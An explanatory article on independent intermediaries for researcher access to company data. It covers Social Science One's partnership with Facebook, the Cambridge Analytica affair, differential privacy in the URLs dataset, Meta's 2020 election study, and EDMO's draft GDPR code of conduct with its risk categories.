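# Independent Intermediary Bodies for Researcher Access to Private Company Data

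## Why companies and researchers use a third party

Private companies hold many of the records that researchers need to study modern societies, such as what people read and post online, which treatments they receive, and how they fare afterwards. An independent intermediary body is an organisation, separate from both the company and the researcher, that helps give researchers access to these records. Intermediaries already operate for clinical trial and health insurance data. Academics and regulators have spent most of a decade trying to set one up for social media data.

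The most useful data for research are also the riskiest to share. The *Report of the European Digital Media Observatory's Working Group* (2022) gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether a platform's algorithm or its users' own choices create political echo chambers. Totals and averages can't answer that question, so the researcher has to follow the same people over months and compare what the platform showed each of them with what each chose to read. Only the platform has those records. The working group, convened by an EU-funded network of fact-checkers, media literacy experts and academics (EDMO), had twelve members from universities, civil society, Meta, Google and Twitter. It pointed out that the longer a study follows a person, the more it reveals about them, so deleting names and birth dates does not make the records anonymous in practice.

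### The two-sided trust problem

In *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships*, the political scientists King and Persily (2019) wrote that a researcher needs complete access to a company's data and to its knowledge of how it produced them, as well as freedom to publish without its approval, but that companies will not give both to the same person. Companies give this access to employees and consultants, who give up the freedom to publish, but not to outside academics, who keep it.

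A company that decides which outsiders can use its data can choose its critics. This can distort a field even if nobody falsifies anything. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which a company supports honest scientists whose methods and interests already suit it and does not interfere with their work. Those scientists publish more and advance faster, which spreads their outlook. The paper also describes "industrial distraction", in which a company funds real research that draws attention to other causes of a harm. Coca-Cola, for example, funded extensive research on the link between obesity and sedentary living.

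*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of the articles, at least one author had a link to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft through recent funding, joint work or employment, but a reader could have spotted a link from the article itself in only 20% of articles. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of all the years of company funding and collaboration. Links were unusually common in work on why people share misinformation and sparse in work on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. This pattern would fit companies steering attention towards users and away from products, but the study does not prove that they did. Scientists who study user behaviour may have more reason to approach a company, and the count covers grants and past jobs as well as access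 to data.

Even a well-run collaboration can leave researchers dependent on the company's permission. Michael Wagner, the outside observer of Meta's joint research with academics on the 2020 US election, judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy. He still declined to recommend the project as a model because it was "independence by permission from Meta", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

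Companies are cautious about sharing data because they cannot take records back once they leave their systems, and users and regulators may blame the company if a researcher leaks them. Trade secrets are also at risk because, as King and Persily noted, sound conclusions from platform data often depend on proprietary facts about the company's policies, procedures and computer systems.

A careful company will therefore want to inspect each project before it releases any data, which brings back the first problem. In a letter that EDMO printed with its report, Meta acknowledged that without an independent reviewer, companies have to check for themselves that researchers will handle data safely, and that such checks are "in tension with researchers' interest in preserving their own independence". Meta and Twitter both supported the creation of an intermediary. An outside review would benefit the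 companies by relieving them of legal uncertainty, and it would also protect the researchers.

### Cambridge Analytica

The Cambridge Analytica affair exposed both dangers within a few weeks. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology academic at the University of Cambridge, ran a personality quiz as an app on Facebook. According to a complaint that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) filed in July 2019, the app gathered profile data from 250,000 to 270,000 American users and from 50 to 65 million of their Facebook friends, who had not taken the quiz. Almost half of the quiz-takers at first refused to share their profiles. The app then promised not to download names or other identifying details, but it still collected their Facebook user IDs. Kogan and Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, used the data to train an algorithm that scored people's personalities, matched the scores to US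 voter records, and used the result for political profiling and targeted advertising. Facebook estimated that the affair affected up to 87 million people, CBS News reported.

The story broke in March 2018. Facebook said Kogan had broken its rules by passing the data on. Kogan replied that he had built the app as a contractor for Cambridge Analytica, not as a university scholar. Facebook also conceded that he had obtained the data legitimately, through channels then open to every developer. Its rule against passing data on did not stop him. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty in a separate FTC case over its handling of users' privacy.

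The other danger is that researchers who depend on a company's goodwill can lose their data overnight, as happened on 4 April 2018. Without warning, Facebook restricted several of its application programming interfaces (APIs), the channels through which outside software requests data from a platform, and shut Instagram's public API months ahead of schedule. Bruns's *After the 'APIcalypse'* reports that important research tools stopped working properly, and that Netvizz, a widely used tool for studying Facebook, later failed a new approval process for reasons Facebook never clarified. Twitter tightened its own rules that July. Bruns, a media scholar who writes openly as an activist for data access, suspects that the platforms used the Cambridge Analytica scandal to frustrate critical research, and still called it "a convenient excuse" in a 2026 keynote, *Nearly a Decade after the APIcalypse*.

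King and Persily drew up their proposal a few days after the scandal broke. It led to the first large attempt at an intermediary, Social Science One's partnership with Facebook, which ran from 2018 to 2023.

### Four jobs for an intermediary

"Intermediary" is a loose word, and much confusion about such bodies comes from treating four separate jobs as one.

Vetting means checking that researchers and their project meet set conditions before they get access. EDMO's *Core Tasks and Principles for an Independent Intermediary Body* (2023), which lists functions for a European body, proposes that reviewers check the researchers' qualifications and methods, the ethics of the study and the plan for protecting the data. The company would then receive a certificate that the project passed, so it would not need to judge the science itself.

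Custody means holding the data, or the system in which researchers analyse them, on behalf of the company that supplied them. EDMO's list of core functions for its proposed body does not include custody, and under the group's 2022 draft rules the platform would run the locked system for the most sensitive data. The draft also requires this system to record what researchers do in it, for good security reasons, so a company with custody could see each query in a critical study while the research was still under way.

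A third party can check the quality of a company's data. A researcher sees only what the company exports, and may mistake a gap for a finding if the export leaves out a group of users. EDMO recommended audits of the "data pipeline", the software that extracts and prepares the records. Qualified researchers would read the code, feed in test records and compare the output with the expected result. The audits would be repeated at regular intervals of no less than six months for data that keep changing.

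The intermediary's last job is to settle disputes. Researchers have had few places to appeal when a platform turns them down or cuts off their access, and platforms have had no neutral body to ask when they suspect a researcher of breaking the rules. EDMO wanted the intermediary to hear both kinds of complaint and resolve them where possible before anyone turns to a regulator for enforcement.

An intermediary can do one job or several. Tech Policy Press' *A Module Playbook for Platform to Researcher Data Access* treats setting standards, vetting individual cases and mediating disputes as separate jobs, and leaves open whether "the same or different entities" should do them. A European trial described by EDMO (2024) divided the work among a French data repository, national regulators, and a scholar who played the part of the intermediary and collected expert reviews. A claim that an intermediary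 "worked" or "failed" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which jobs it had.

In *Alternatives to Social Science One*, Levi and Rajala (2020) considered a third party reasonable for highly sensitive records about individuals but doubted that every type of data calls for one. An independent report for the UK government described a "direct access model", in which online services accredit researchers and give them data while a regulator enforces the rules. This could be cheaper and quicker, but the company would initially choose the researchers, so the model's fairness would depend on how closely the regulator supervises the company.

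### Codebooks, pseudonymised data and secure environments

Researchers cannot ask for data they do not know exist. A codebook lists the variables in a dataset and describes how each was produced. The codebooks in EDMO's 2022 draft would also include roughly how many people the dataset covers and in which countries, how complete and accurate it is, and what errors the company's privacy measures may have introduced. Because a codebook contains no personal data, a company can publish it, and researchers can use it to plan a study before they are vetted.

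Pseudonymised data are records about individuals in which codes replace names, and a key stored separately links the codes to people. Under EU law they are still personal data, because someone could identify the people by using the key or by combining the records with other sources. A study's results can also make people easier to identify. EDMO gives the example of a study which finds that a handful of users interact with posts about self-harm at very high rates.

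A secure processing environment is a locked computer system in which researchers analyse data without taking them away. EDMO's draft requires a close equivalent, the "virtual clean room", for the highest-risk projects. Researchers log in, bring their own data if they wish, run their analyses and export the results, while technical barriers keep the sensitive records inside. The working group also considered a stricter design, modelled on the HathiTrust Research Center, a service for analysing large collections of books. Researchers using that service send in code and get output back without seeing the texts. The group decided against recommending this design for platform data because researchers who cannot look at the data can hardly explore them or find mistakes in their own code.

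### Who answers for personal data

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation's responsibility for personal data depends on what it does with the data, even if its contract describes its role differently. A controller decides why and how to use the data and carries the main responsibility. Organisations that make these decisions together are joint controllers. A processor handles data only on a controller's instructions and has fewer duties.

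In EDMO's reading, the company in an ordinary project is the controller when it prepares and shares the data, and the researcher's university becomes the controller for the research. The law treats research as compatible with whatever purpose the company first collected the data for. The company therefore needs no new legal ground to share the data if proper safeguards are in place, though the university needs its own legal ground for the research.

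Under the GDPR, when several organisations take part in the same processing and it harms someone, each can owe the entire compensation unless it proves that it was not in any way responsible. An organisation that pays can then try to recover the others' shares. A company that helps set the research questions is more likely to count as a joint controller and share this liability, whereas insisting on security measures does not by itself make it one. This gives companies a reason to stay out of the substance of research, as researchers want them to.

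An intermediary that stores data strictly on a company's instructions fits the definition of a processor, while one that decides what the data are for looks like a controller. An intermediary that avoids custody of the data may still be a controller, because European courts have held that an organisation can be a joint controller without having access to the data.

The GDPR permits sharing data for research but does not require it. Before the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), access depended on platforms' voluntary initiatives, which left "limited research possibilities", according to the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán's guidance, *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). Article 40 of the DSA requires the largest platforms and search engines to give data to vetted researchers who study the risks these services pose to society. A national regulator, the Digital Services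 Coordinator, decides on researchers' applications and formally demands the data from the platform through a "reasoned request".

### From company records to AI models

EDMO's 2023 paper counted generative AI companies among the holders of data that researchers need. Some researchers also want to change these companies' models and see what happens, for instance to learn whether training on a narrow set of bad examples alters a model's behaviour elsewhere. They cannot do this on their own with a closed model, because the developer keeps the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. Training access here means permission for an outside researcher to fine-tune a closed model, which is to train it further on chosen data, and study the result.

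Much the same trust problem arises when researchers want to train a company's AI model. A developer that decides who may train its model can favour friendly researchers, and one that hands out the weights gives away its most valuable secret and cannot take it back. The experience with social media, clinical trial and insurance data raises the question of whether an intermediary could arrange training access to frontier models, the most capable of their time, and on what conditions.

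## Social Science One and Facebook, 2018 to 2023

King and Persily proposed dividing research on company data between two groups of academics, because they had given up on finding a researcher whom a company would trust with both its secrets and the freedom to publish. One group would have access to the secrets, the other would be free to publish, and rules would govern what one group could tell the other. King and Persily likened this to constitutional design, the study of how divided societies can share power. They founded Social Science One to test the idea, with Facebook as the first company.

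### The two-part design

A partnership of this kind begins when the company agrees to a broad topic. A commission of well-known senior academics then acts as the trusted third party. A few core members sign confidentiality agreements and go inside the company, where they can ask about any data, product, policy or computer system relevant to the topic. They also work with the company's data scientists, who know a lot that isn't documented. In exchange, core members cannot publish anything based on what they see without the company's approval, and they cannot apply for the project's grants.

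Once the commission knows what data the company holds, it picks questions that some of the data could answer and announces an open competition. Outside academics apply, peer reviewers assess the proposals, and the commission chooses the winners. The winners get the data and can publish without needing the company's approval. The commission also gives them whatever background it can without revealing trade secrets.

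King and Persily thought this resolved the conflict between access and freedom to publish because commission members could learn trade secrets but not publish them, while outside academics could publish but would never learn the secrets. Outside academics could still trust the data because respected colleagues had seen where it came from and would vouch for it. The commission could also steer applicants away from risky projects without giving the reason. For instance, it could turn down a proposal on the subject of a lawsuit involving Facebook, because a court might force the researchers to hand over their material.

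The commission's only leverage over Facebook was publicity. If Facebook withheld relevant information, the commission had "the right and the obligation" to report this publicly, according to Social Science One's *About Us*.

Facebook kept considerable control. The company and the funders together appointed the first co-chairs, King and Persily. Facebook also had to agree to the topic, and it described the focus as "entirely prospective", meaning upcoming elections. The 2016 US election and the Brexit referendum had prompted the project, but the data would start in January 2017, after both votes. Social Science One's *Our Facebook Partnership* allowed Facebook to reject a proposal or publication only for breaking the law or endangering users' privacy. King and Persily's paper lists wider grounds on which a company could step in, including harm to its competitive standing. King and Persily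 defended these rights by arguing that no company would take part without them, and that charities and governments also choose the topics they fund.

### Foundations, the Social Science Research Council and Harvard

Eight American and British charitable foundations of differing political outlooks funded the project, so that no research money would come from Facebook. They included the Charles Koch Foundation, the Hewlett Foundation and Omidyar Network. The foundations pooled their money so that none could steer a particular study, and they had no formal say over who received grants. The Hewlett Foundation's *Social Science Research Council* (2018) records a $1 million grant in May of that year.

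The money went through the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), an independent American nonprofit that also ran the peer review. Harvard's Institute for Quantitative Social Science, which King directs, housed Social Science One and supplied its staff.

The first call for proposals came out on 11 July 2018 and offered grants of up to $50,000 and up to 12 months of access. SSRC's *Social Media and Democracy Research Grants* (2018) describes three rounds of review. SSRC first sent each application to between three and ten outside reviewers. Two members of an ethics panel then read each finalist's proposal closely and wrote a report on possible harms. King and Persily made the final choice, acting "like editors at a scholarly journal".

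Successful applicants could run only the analyses described in their proposals, and any new type of analysis needed a new application. They could not run experiments, at least at first, or focus their work on Facebook's "internal corporate policies, decisions, or product development". Social Science One and Facebook could both monitor the researchers' code. Of the four jobs an intermediary can do, Social Science One was in charge of vetting and was supposed to vouch for the data, while Facebook kept custody of it.

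### The URLs dataset: two months that became twenty

The first dataset was to cover the web addresses (URLs) that people post on Facebook. In its *Public Launch*, Social Science One promised about a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data on almost every public link that Facebook users anywhere had clicked on, including when people clicked and what types of people they were. Researchers could use it to find out, for example, which age groups read false news stories.

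King and Persily expected the preparation to take about two months. According to their account in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research*, it took twenty, most of them spent negotiating with Facebook over its "increasingly conservative views of privacy and the law". The company sometimes argued that the GDPR and its settlement with the FTC barred researchers from analysing individual-level data, even with identities removed. King and Persily disagreed, citing guidance from the EU's data protection supervisor. But they conceded that Facebook, which had just agreed to a $5 billion penalty, would be the one to pay if their reading was wrong.

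Facebook also wasn't technically ready. It hired about twenty people for the project and had to build much of the system from scratch. In 2019 it released a reduced dataset of about 32 million links, which Social Science One said covered only links that users had shared publicly more than 100 times. For each link, the dataset included the number of public shares, any fact-check results and the number of users who had reported it as false news, spam or hate speech, but not how many people had seen or clicked on it. As a stopgap, over 80 researchers could use CrowdTangle, a Facebook tool for following posts on public pages.

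On 11 December 2019, the eight members of the project's European advisory committee, led by Claes de Vreese of the University of Amsterdam, published a statement through Social Science One. They called the situation "untenable" and the cut-down dataset "extremely limited in scientific value". King and Persily also signed the statement. It was close to the public report that their design required when a company broke its agreement, although it did not formally accuse Facebook of a breach. The signatories also disclosed that the project's funders had begun to withdraw.

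The committee asked that, within six months, Facebook deliver the promised data, the big platforms put in writing any legal obstacles they claimed to face, and regulators say clearly what companies can share. It also wanted independent auditors to verify platform data, since every finding depended on trusting the companies to have supplied complete and accurate records.

Facebook released the full dataset on 13 February 2020. It now included views, clicks, shares and reactions, broken down by country, month, age and gender, and for Americans also by political leaning. Facebook kept adding months of data, and the dataset had nearly quadrupled by the time of Social Science One's *Request for Proposals*, last updated in April 2023.

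| Stage | Links | Size | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise, July 2018 | Almost all public links clicked on | About a petabyte | Not stated at launch |
| Cut-down release, 2019 | About 32 million | 544 million values | January 2017 to February 2019 |
| Full release, February 2020 | About 38 million | Over 10 trillion values | January 2017 to July 2019 |
| Enlarged version | About 57 million | Nearly 40 trillion values | January 2017 to February 2021 |

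Between the second and third stages, the number of links rose by only about a fifth, but the number of values grew more than 18,000-fold. The 2019 version lacked nearly everything a study of audiences would need.

### The funders' verdict

The full release came too late for the foundations. Hewlett had commissioned an independent evaluation from Amy O'Hara and Jodi Nelson and made it public in early 2020. *Lessons learned and our continued pledge to uncover the impact* (Drinkwater, 2020) summarised the findings for Omidyar Network the day after the release. O'Hara and Nelson concluded that the project did not succeed, that its design had important flaws, and that Social Science One had not met its obligations to the funders.

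Omidyar had promised $1.35 million if the project reached certain milestones, but never paid it. Omidyar had also hired its own technologist to judge whether the early data were good enough for the research. Drinkwater admitted that the funders, in their hurry, had made mistakes over governance and had underestimated how hard it would be for researchers to get the data. She still put most of the blame on Facebook for missing the deadline.

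The funder's account is not neutral, since it explains where the funder's own money went, but King and Persily's account of the delay agrees with it on the main point. Social Science One could choose researchers quickly enough, but it had no way to make Facebook deliver the data. Neither the prospect of public criticism nor the foundations' threat to withhold money hurried the company much. The threat gave Facebook little apparent reason to act, since the money was going to the researchers.

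SSRC later stopped taking part in the reviews. Social Science One then reviewed three-page proposals itself and offered data access without a grant. Researchers' universities had to sign a contract with Facebook that the company called "strictly non-negotiable", and every researcher needed a Facebook account in good standing.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy was the compromise that allowed the full dataset to be released. It adds random noise to statistics so that nobody can tell from them whether a particular person's records were included. Facebook had first planned to use k-anonymity, which makes each person's record indistinguishable from those of at least k − 1 others. Privacy specialists objected that k-anonymity gave no substantial guarantee, according to *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (Kifer, Messing and colleagues, 2020).

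The formal definition compares two datasets, D and D′, which are identical except that one of them also contains a certain person's records. Let M be the randomised procedure that turns a dataset into published figures, and S any set of figures it might produce. M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε limits how much one person's records can change the probability of any result, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. When both are close to zero, readers of the published figures learn almost nothing about whether any one person was in the data.

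Facebook used a weaker version in which the two datasets differ by a single action, such as one person's click on one link. Protecting each click separately does less to hide somebody who clicks on thousands of links. Facebook therefore added enough noise to give 99% of users roughly the protection of the full definition. Kifer and colleagues, most of whom had advised Facebook on the release, called this "a principled compromise" and told organisations that use it to keep working towards the full version.

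The noise came from a normal distribution centred on zero. People see far more links than they share, so the view counts needed especially heavy noise. *Exact Privacy Analysis of the Gaussian Sparse Histogram Mechanism* (Karrer, Kifer and colleagues, 2022) gives a standard deviation of 2,228 for views, with ε at 0.349 and δ at one in 100,000, citing the dataset's codebook. Since e^0.349 is about 1.42, the protected records can raise the probability of any result by at most about 42%, plus δ.

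#### A worked example

Each row of the main table covers one link in one country and month, for one age group and gender. Suppose 300 German women aged 25 to 34 saw a link in May 2018. Facebook adds a random number to the 300 before any researcher sees the count. The published figure has about a two-in-three chance of falling between −1,928 and 2,528, and about a 45% chance of being negative.

If nobody in this group saw a second link, a researcher comparing the two published figures would correctly pick out the link with 300 views about 54% of the time, hardly better than chance. For a link with a million views in the row, the published figure will usually be within half a per cent of the true number.

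Adding up the rows for a rarely viewed link doesn't produce a usable total, because each row has its own noise. To find a link's total views in Germany over the 31 months of the 2020 release, a researcher has to add up 651 rows, one for each combination of seven age categories (including one for unknown ages), three genders and 31 months. The noise in that total has a standard deviation of 2,228 times the square root of 651, or almost 57,000 views. Meta's *URL Shares FAQ* suggests using only the first month or so after someone first posts a link, when most of the activity occurs. That leaves 21 rows and reduces the standard deviation to about 10,000 views, which is still far too large for a link that a few thousand people saw.

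The noise was smaller relative to the total when researchers added up many links of the same kind. If 10,000 false news stories each had 300 views in a given row, the true total would be 3 million and the noise about 223,000, or 7%. Researchers could therefore study how false stories as a class reached older and younger people, but could not follow one obscure rumour through a small country. Facebook also left out any link with fewer than about 100 public shares.

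King and Persily argued that using the noisy data with the right methods would usually be like having a large sample instead of the whole dataset. This is reasonable for averages across many links, but less so for research on disinformation, which may focus entirely on a small number of links. King and Persily acknowledged that the noise might rule out some valid research questions.

Noise can bias a result as well as make it less precise. Suppose a researcher uses noisy view counts to predict something else. If the true counts vary about as much as the noise does, an ordinary regression will find a relationship only half as strong as the real one. In more complicated analyses, a noisy variable can exaggerate an effect or even reverse its sign. Evans and King (2022), in *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases*, developed corrections that remove this bias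 from linear regressions and descriptive statistics but widen the margins of error.

Some researchers were able to use the data despite the noise added for differential privacy. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) used the data to study ideological segregation and the quality of news. The paper first checked that the noise was small compared with the denominators of its ratios, then calculated the worst-case error in those ratios. The European working group discussed in the next section nevertheless rejected differential privacy for its own proposal.

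### The missing half of American users

In September 2021 Facebook admitted that the dataset covered only about half of its US users, those who had engaged with political pages enough to make their leanings clear, according to *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (Alba, 2021) in the *New York Times*. Facebook had told researchers that everyone was included. The figures for other countries did not appear to be affected.

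Facebook admitted the error in its data during one of its monthly calls with researchers, according to a *Washington Post* report quoted in Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*. About three dozen people were on the call, and the company apologised for the effect on their work. The *Post* reported that the error had affected the findings of an unknown number of papers.

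The effect of the error depended on the research question. Researchers comparing politically engaged Americans with everyone else had no data on the second group. But Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) re-ran an earlier study on the corrected data and found that their results hardly changed. The faulty data had overstated the share of clicks that went to fake news, which made Facebook look worse. This makes it less likely that the error was a deliberate attempt to flatter the company.

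#### Why Social Science One missed it

Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found the fault, according to Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data* (2021). He noticed that the figures in a report Facebook published in August 2021, on the most widely viewed content on its platform, didn't match those in the dataset. Giglietto was close to the intermediary, as one of the eight members of its European advisory committee who had asked for independent audits in 2019, but he caught the error only after Facebook happened to publish other figures that he could compare.

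The commission was supposed to catch the missing data. Its core members were supposed to have complete access to Facebook's data and to certify what the company handed over. Differential privacy can't explain why they missed the gap, because random noise largely cancels out in national totals, where the absence of half the country's users would still show.

The more likely explanation is that nobody outside Facebook checked how the company built the tables. Facebook's staff produced them by condensing about an exabyte (a billion gigabytes) of raw records. An outsider could have found the gap by reading the code that selected the users or by comparing the totals with a reliable outside figure, but researchers had few such figures. In its guidance, Meta discouraged them from checking the dataset against CrowdTangle, which covered different accounts, and it said it couldn't supply all the summary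 statistics they asked for because each one would use up some of the privacy guarantee.

The committee's December 2019 statement suggests that King and Persily knew about this weakness. As the commission's co-chairs, they signed its call for someone else to audit Facebook's data, which they would hardly have needed to do if the commission had been auditing the data itself. They went ahead with the release two months later without that audit. The right to ask a company questions is of limited use against an honest mistake, because the company doesn't know there is anything to disclose.

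Cody Buntain, one of the researchers who used the data, drew the same lesson. *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* quotes his remark to the *Times* that researchers had worried at the start about whether to trust the data and "should have demanded more effort to show validity".

### The 2020 election study

King and Persily also helped start a second project with Facebook, whose parent company renamed itself Meta in 2021. They recommended two scholars to the company, Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University, who put together a team of 17 academics to study how Facebook and Instagram affected the 2020 US election.

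This project dropped the two-part design, and the same academics both worked closely with Meta's researchers and published the results. The academics decided what to test, how to analyse it and how to present the findings, and an outside academic was lead author of every paper. They registered their plans in advance so that nobody could change a hypothesis after seeing the results. Executives and other Meta staff outside the research team were not to see the findings until a few weeks before publication.

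Meta paid for the study, but the academics took no money from the company. Michael Wagner, the project's outside observer, told Tech Policy Press that academics who work with social media companies often become temporary employees, which gives them access to the raw records. Stroud and Tucker's team refused that arrangement to stay independent, so Meta's staff kept the individual-level data and ran the analyses, while the academics checked the code and sometimes watched on a shared screen.

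#### Experiments and results

The researchers asked for volunteers and surveyed them several times, adding a round after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. In the experiments, they changed what randomly chosen volunteers saw. Some got a chronological feed instead of the one Facebook's algorithm arranged. Others no longer saw posts their friends had reshared, or saw less from sources that shared their politics. Meta would not let the academics invent their own features, so they could test the effect of removing or replacing existing features, but not whether a better design would reduce polarisation.

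The team had hoped to publish in summer 2021, but the first four papers did not appear until 27 July 2023, in *Science* and *Nature*. CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), from Tucker's research centre at New York University, summarises them. The algorithms had a very strong influence on what people saw, and conservatives and liberals saw largely different political news. Changing important parts of the algorithms for about three months did not detectably change the volunteers' political attitudes, but removing reshared posts reduced people's knowledge of politics.

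Later papers had similar results. In one experiment, some volunteers deactivated their accounts for six weeks before the election, which slightly reduced their political participation, mostly online. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* describes another experiment, in which removing political adverts for six weeks had no detectable effect on polarisation, knowledge or turnout.

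These findings are limited in scope. Wagner pointed out that an election campaign is probably the hardest time to reduce polarisation, because most people have already made up their minds. The experiments also changed only a few people's feeds, while everyone around them kept using Facebook as before. If the platform had polarised the country over ten years, three months of a different feed would be unlikely to undo it.

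#### Independence by permission

Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, reached his verdict of "independence by permission" after sitting in on 350 online meetings and conducting 41 interviews with Meta's researchers, members of the academics' team and others.

The lead academics on one paper asked Meta for network data, the records of who follows whom, and understood the company to have refused. After *Science* had accepted the paper, one of them said this was a pity, and a Meta researcher replied that they could have used network data, since another paper in the same project did. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was a misunderstanding. Former Meta employees had told him that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information. Outsiders who don't know what data exist can't ask precise questions, which is the problem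 codebooks are meant to solve.

The order of publication raised similar doubts. Meta's researchers suggested finishing the experiments first, and told Wagner that they expected these to show the smallest effects. They also had a good practical reason, since experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to publish in a leading journal. The academics agreed, and the first headlines were favourable to Meta.

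Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) claimed that the outside researchers had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout". Wagner's account supports this claim for interpreting the results, but not for accessing the data or choosing the interventions. Some participants shared his reservations. Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* (2023) reported that they valued the access but warned against using the same model again.

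#### Disputes over the findings

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, presented the first papers as further evidence that the key features of Meta's platforms do not "alone" cause harmful polarisation. Meta wanted to release his statement before the papers appeared, but held it back after Stroud and Tucker objected strongly. Once it was public, some of the academics disputed Clegg's reading, as did the journal *Science*. Wagner said that Clegg had gone beyond the evidence and that no serious scholar had claimed social media was the only cause. The academics had refused to meet Meta's public relations staff and hired their own, which let them respond independently but did not stop Meta from describing the results as it liked.

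Around the 2020 election, Meta made temporary emergency changes to its algorithm, partly to show people less material from untrustworthy sources. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2024 that these changes overlapped with the feed experiment, so the volunteers in the comparison group were not seeing Facebook's usual feed. If they are right, the experiment was still a fair test of the algorithm Meta was running in those months, but it is weaker evidence about the algorithm before and after. A company that can change its product during a study can affect the result even if it doesn't alter the data.

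### Social Science One today

Social Science One's *Partnerships* explains that the organization now runs only a few projects itself and mainly advises academics elsewhere on negotiating with companies. It also works with Microsoft on free software for differential privacy. That partnership was much quicker to set up than the one with Facebook, probably in part because the software doesn't require Microsoft to hand over user records.

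Social Science One still lists the Facebook dataset among its achievements, although Meta has since produced a version of the URLs data with records about individuals, which featured in a European trial. The organisation's *Our Mission* describes plans for a consortium of university research centres that would share what they know about getting data from companies. A researcher working alone may have to deal with separate teams of a company's lawyers, product managers and press officers, and then start again with the lawyers and ethics boards at their own university. The consortium would let them show both the company and the university an agreement that others had already signed.

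## The European proposal for an independent intermediary, 2021 to 2023

In December 2019, Social Science One's European advisers asked platforms to put their legal objections in writing and regulators to say clearly what companies may share. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) took up much the same problem on 24 November 2020, when it invited comments on whether a code of conduct for data sharing would help and whether EDMO was the right body to organise the drafting. Researchers, platforms and civil society groups answered yes to both questions.

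### A code of conduct under the GDPR

Platforms had repeatedly cited the GDPR as a barrier. They argued that the law left unclear how a company could share personal data with researchers and what the legal consequences would be, and many researchers shared the concern. Article 40 of the GDPR offers a way to settle such questions without new legislation. It lets organisations in a field write a code of conduct that explains how the GDPR applies to their work. Once a data protection authority approves the code, organisations can sign it to show that they comply. (The DSA's Article 40 is a separate provision that happens to have the same number.)

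A GDPR code of conduct can't force a company to share data, but it can remove legal uncertainty as an excuse for refusing, because the company's lawyers could point to a procedure that a regulator has approved. An approved code could also provide a legal route for sending data to researchers outside the EU.

EDMO chose Rebekah Tromble, who directs the Institute for Data, Democracy and Politics at George Washington University, to chair the drafting group. The other eleven members were six academic researchers, one person each from the campaign group Access Now and the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, and one employee each from Meta, Twitter and Google. The academics included Claes de Vreese, who had led Social Science One's European advisory committee. AWO, a data rights agency, drafted the text and gave legal advice.

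The group held ten meetings between June and November 2021 and published its report, with the draft code, on 31 May 2022. A majority of members approved publication, and all of them backed the recommendation to create an independent intermediary.

### From codebook to data sharing agreement

The draft code applies to research whose explicit aim is to add to society's collective knowledge. The institution must be a nonprofit with a state-recognised public-interest mission and research as one of its main aims. Universities and some civil society groups qualify, but police, intelligence and defence bodies do not. An institution must also be able to explain who funds it, and it can't give a funder with decisive influence over it early or privileged access to results. The group did not design the code for health data or communications records, because national laws on these vary too much.

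Researchers start a project with the codebook. Platforms have to publish codebooks and answer questions about them and about data they don't list. Platforms should also offer each dataset in several versions, for example with age ranges instead of birth years, so that researchers get no more detail than their project needs.

The researcher then writes a proposal. Its main part is a data plan, which names each variable the project needs and ties any personal data to a research question or hypothesis. In the plan, the researcher also lists other data to combine with the platform's, rates the project's risk and proposes safeguards to match. The university's data protection officer must approve the plan in writing and review it at least once a year. Separate reviewers check the ethics and the methods.

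Researchers who don't yet know exactly what to ask can go through the procedure twice, first for an exploratory study and then for the main one. The second application covers only what has changed. Social Science One's rules were stricter, and grantees could run only the analyses they had described in advance.

The platform then reviews the proposal. If it accepts that the research qualifies and the safeguards are adequate, the two sides sign a data sharing agreement that binds them to those safeguards.

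### The risk score

The draft's risk score is a position on a two-by-two grid. One axis measures how far the research departs from what users would reasonably expect, and the other measures how much the research, or misuse of its data, could harm them.

Users' expectations of privacy depend on where they post. In 2022 anyone could read most posts on Twitter, and journalists often quoted them, so a politician could hardly expect a tweet to stay private. Ordinary users may expect more privacy. EDMO cited a 2021 Pew Research Center survey in which a substantial number of Americans with public Twitter accounts believed their accounts were private. On Facebook, even a group set to "public" may exist only to plan a family reunion, and its members would not expect strangers to study their posts. A television presenter's fan group is different, at least for the presenter's own posts.

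To judge possible harm, researchers start with the traits that the GDPR specially protects, such as health, religion and political opinions. They ask whether the study could reveal these traits, alone or combined with other data stored in the same place, and how likely somebody is to expose them by accident or on purpose.

The grid has four risk categories, from A (highest) to D (lowest). The group gave harm more weight than expectations, so a harmful but expected use ranks as riskier than a harmless but unexpected one.

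| Category | Would users expect it? | Possible harm | How researchers get the data | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | High | Locked "clean room" run by the platform | Technical barriers stop high-risk data from leaving |
| B | Yes | High | Usually a restricted API | Encrypted storage; password plus a second login check or a secure private connection |
| C | No | Low | Usually a restricted API | Password; encrypted storage recommended |
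| D | Yes | Low | No special channel | Basic safeguards only |

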